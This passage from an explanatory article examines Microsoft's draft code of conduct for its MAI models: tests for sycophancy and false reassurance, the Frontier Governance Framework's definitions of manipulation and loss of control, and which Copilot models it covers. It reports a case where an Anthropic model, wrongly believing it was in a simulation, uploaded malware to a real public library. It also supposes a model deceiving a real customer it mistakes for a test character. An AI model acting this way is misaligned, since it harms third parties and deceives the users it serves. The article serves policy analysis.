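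As an invented example, transparency might include two traits, stating that the model is an AI and not implying that it has feelings. The reply "I'm an AI, but I care about you and I'll always be here" would get full marks on the first and fail the second. A single transparency score would fall somewhere in the middle, and the training team would not know what to fix.

Several of the reported tests bear on honesty:

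- Artificial nature: does the model make clear that it is artificial when a user is looking for an emotional bond?
- Causal claims: does it avoid claiming that one thing caused another without evidence?
- False reassurance: does it refrain from telling people that all is well when it has no basis for this?

The disclosure test is stricter than a requirement to show a notice at the bottom of a window, because it covers what the model says when a user is most likely to forget the notice.

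The test on causal claims overlaps with groundedness. If a shop's records show a new window display in April and higher sales in May, "The display brought in more customers" goes beyond the records, and a groundedness detector should flag it. But the detector needs the records, whereas the new test can apply in an ordinary chat where the shopkeeper mentions the two events and asks what happened.

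False reassurance is further from anything that Microsoft's software currently checks. For example, a user who has found a lump asks whether to worry, and the model replies, "I'm sure it's nothing." Even if the lump proves harmless, the model had no grounds for being sure. A groundedness check has no source to compare the reply against, and the user may well give it a thumbs-up. The test for false reassurance comes closest to measuring the harmful kind of sycophancy, where comfort replaces information the user needs.

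A model could pass the tests on causes and reassurance by never explaining or comforting anyone, so a good test set would include cases where the confident answer is right, such as a parent who asks whether a baby's hiccups are dangerous. Microsoft recognises that many of the 15 behaviours can conflict and that good measures of human wellbeing don't yet exist.

Another scenario checks whether a model refuses to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for a user. This protects the user's autonomy but does little to prevent the user from being misled. If a user asks whether to sign a lease for a café, a model could pass by replying that only the user can decide, without mentioning that the expected sales would barely cover the rent.

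The published examples are synthetic conversations that Microsoft produced with MAI-Thinking-1, its own reasoning model and one of the models the draft is supposed to govern. This is cheap and avoids using anyone's private chats, but a model that fails to detect a certain kind of flattery is unlikely to produce a good test for it. Invented users also tend to be more orderly than real ones, who change the subject, get upset and argue for twenty messages.

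If Microsoft uses other language models to grade the answers, scoring by trait may be the hardest part, because the AI judges in *Gotta Catch them all* were poor at telling forms of sycophancy apart. Microsoft would need to compare a sample of the models' scores with human verdicts and publish the agreement for each trait.

### Manipulation as a large-scale risk

The draft is meant to work alongside the Standard and, for the most capable models, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). The February version assesses advanced models for dangerous abilities, including help with mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, expert-level autonomous work and two abilities that involve deception.

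The framework defines harmful manipulation as a model's ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale". It describes loss of control as a model undermining human control through "adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms" until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. Microsoft had therefore addressed deceptive AI in a governance document before the draft appeared, but only as a threat to society or to the people in charge of the model.

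The framework covers what a model is able to do, while the draft sets rules for what it does. The framework would flag a model capable of running a huge propaganda campaign, even if the model never ran one. It would not flag a much weaker model that told someone a dangerous symptom was harmless, which is reasonable for a document about catastrophes.

The words "at scale" and "strategically" both narrow the definition. Microsoft's consumer products give 50 million health answers each day. If one in 10,000 were falsely reassuring, that would be 5,000 a day. This is a large scale, but the answers would result from a slight tendency repeated many times, not from a strategy. The framework's definition probably excludes them, although they could do more total harm than a deliberate campaign that few people believed.

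The draft carries the phrase over into its Absolute Constraints. Help Net Security describes the constraint on large-scale manipulation as a limit on what models may help people do, which would cover a political operative who wants 10,000 fake personal stories. ITPro describes it as a ban on manipulation by the models themselves. On either account, the ban that no operator can lift applies only to large-scale manipulation, so someone whom a single chatbot talks into a bad loan has to rely on the lesser provisions.

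### Whether models will follow it

The draft won't affect a model's behavior until training or some other control makes the model follow it, and Microsoft has not yet used it to train its models. Microsoft opened a six-week consultation in September and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the document will guide model development in 2027 and beyond. If an MAI model flattered a user in autumn 2026, that is therefore not evidence that training on the draft failed.

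Anthropic's experience suggests that training on such a document will help only to a limited extent. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, told the Harvard panel that he would not claim Claude follows its constitution "100 percent of the time". In one case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model reasoned its way to the false conclusion that it was working in a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library, which removed it within an hour. The upload arguably broke one of the constitution's absolute rules.

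A similar failure can affect honesty. A model that has fully learned the rule against deceiving users may still tell a real customer something false if it misidentifies them as a test character.

Hennis, a consultant who advises companies on AI governance, makes the most detailed criticism of the draft. He notes that Microsoft calls the document a "north star" in its conclusion and says it does not guarantee how models perform today. The draft also does not replace a company's own safety, legal or governance checks. He advises buyers to treat it as evidence of Microsoft's position and not as a control, since a customer can't verify that the models comply. He still finds it useful where it names behaviour specific enough to test, such as hiding actions from auditors, because a customer can compare what a model does with what Microsoft said it should do and complain about any difference.

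By that standard, the rules on honesty towards users are among the weaker ones. An auditor can check whether a log is complete, but judging whether an answer deceived someone depends on what they believed before and after, and on how much a fair answer would have included. Microsoft doesn't appear to have replied to Hennis publicly, but it invited this kind of objection when it asked in its consultation, "Where is the language too loose to evaluate?" It could start by defining "deceive" with a few worked examples, including one where every sentence is true, which would give the evaluations something firmer to measure.

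Help Net Security reports that Microsoft also plans adversarial testing, safety evaluations, and reviews before and after release. These could show whether the models follow the draft, provided that Microsoft publishes the results as well as the methods. Its product documentation has so far tended to give only the methods.

### Which products it covers

The draft's glossary limits it to MAI models, including those that operators deploy. It doesn't cover other companies' models merely because Microsoft uses or hosts them. For example, Microsoft AI's website says MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is built into GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers. The draft would apply to what that model writes, but not to an answer from another company's model in the same assistant.

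This leaves out much of what people know as Copilot, which runs largely on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The result is also odd for emotional influence, because Microsoft warns developers about GPT-5 models that write as though they had feelings, but the draft bans such claims outright only in models Microsoft trained itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic have their own rules against sycophancy, which partly fill this gap. But Microsoft didn't write those rules and can't revise them, and a user who gets a flattering answer from Copilot may not know which company's model produced it or whose rules it broke.

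The draft's rules may apply to more users if more Microsoft products switch to MAI models. Until 2025, a contract with OpenAI prevented Microsoft from building powerful general-purpose models. Suleyman now wants Microsoft to be among the companies releasing the most advanced models by 2027, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* notes that the company presents the MAI models as an alternative to the OpenAI technology it has relied on for years. In the meantime, Hennis suggests that buyers ask which family of models powers each feature they pay for.
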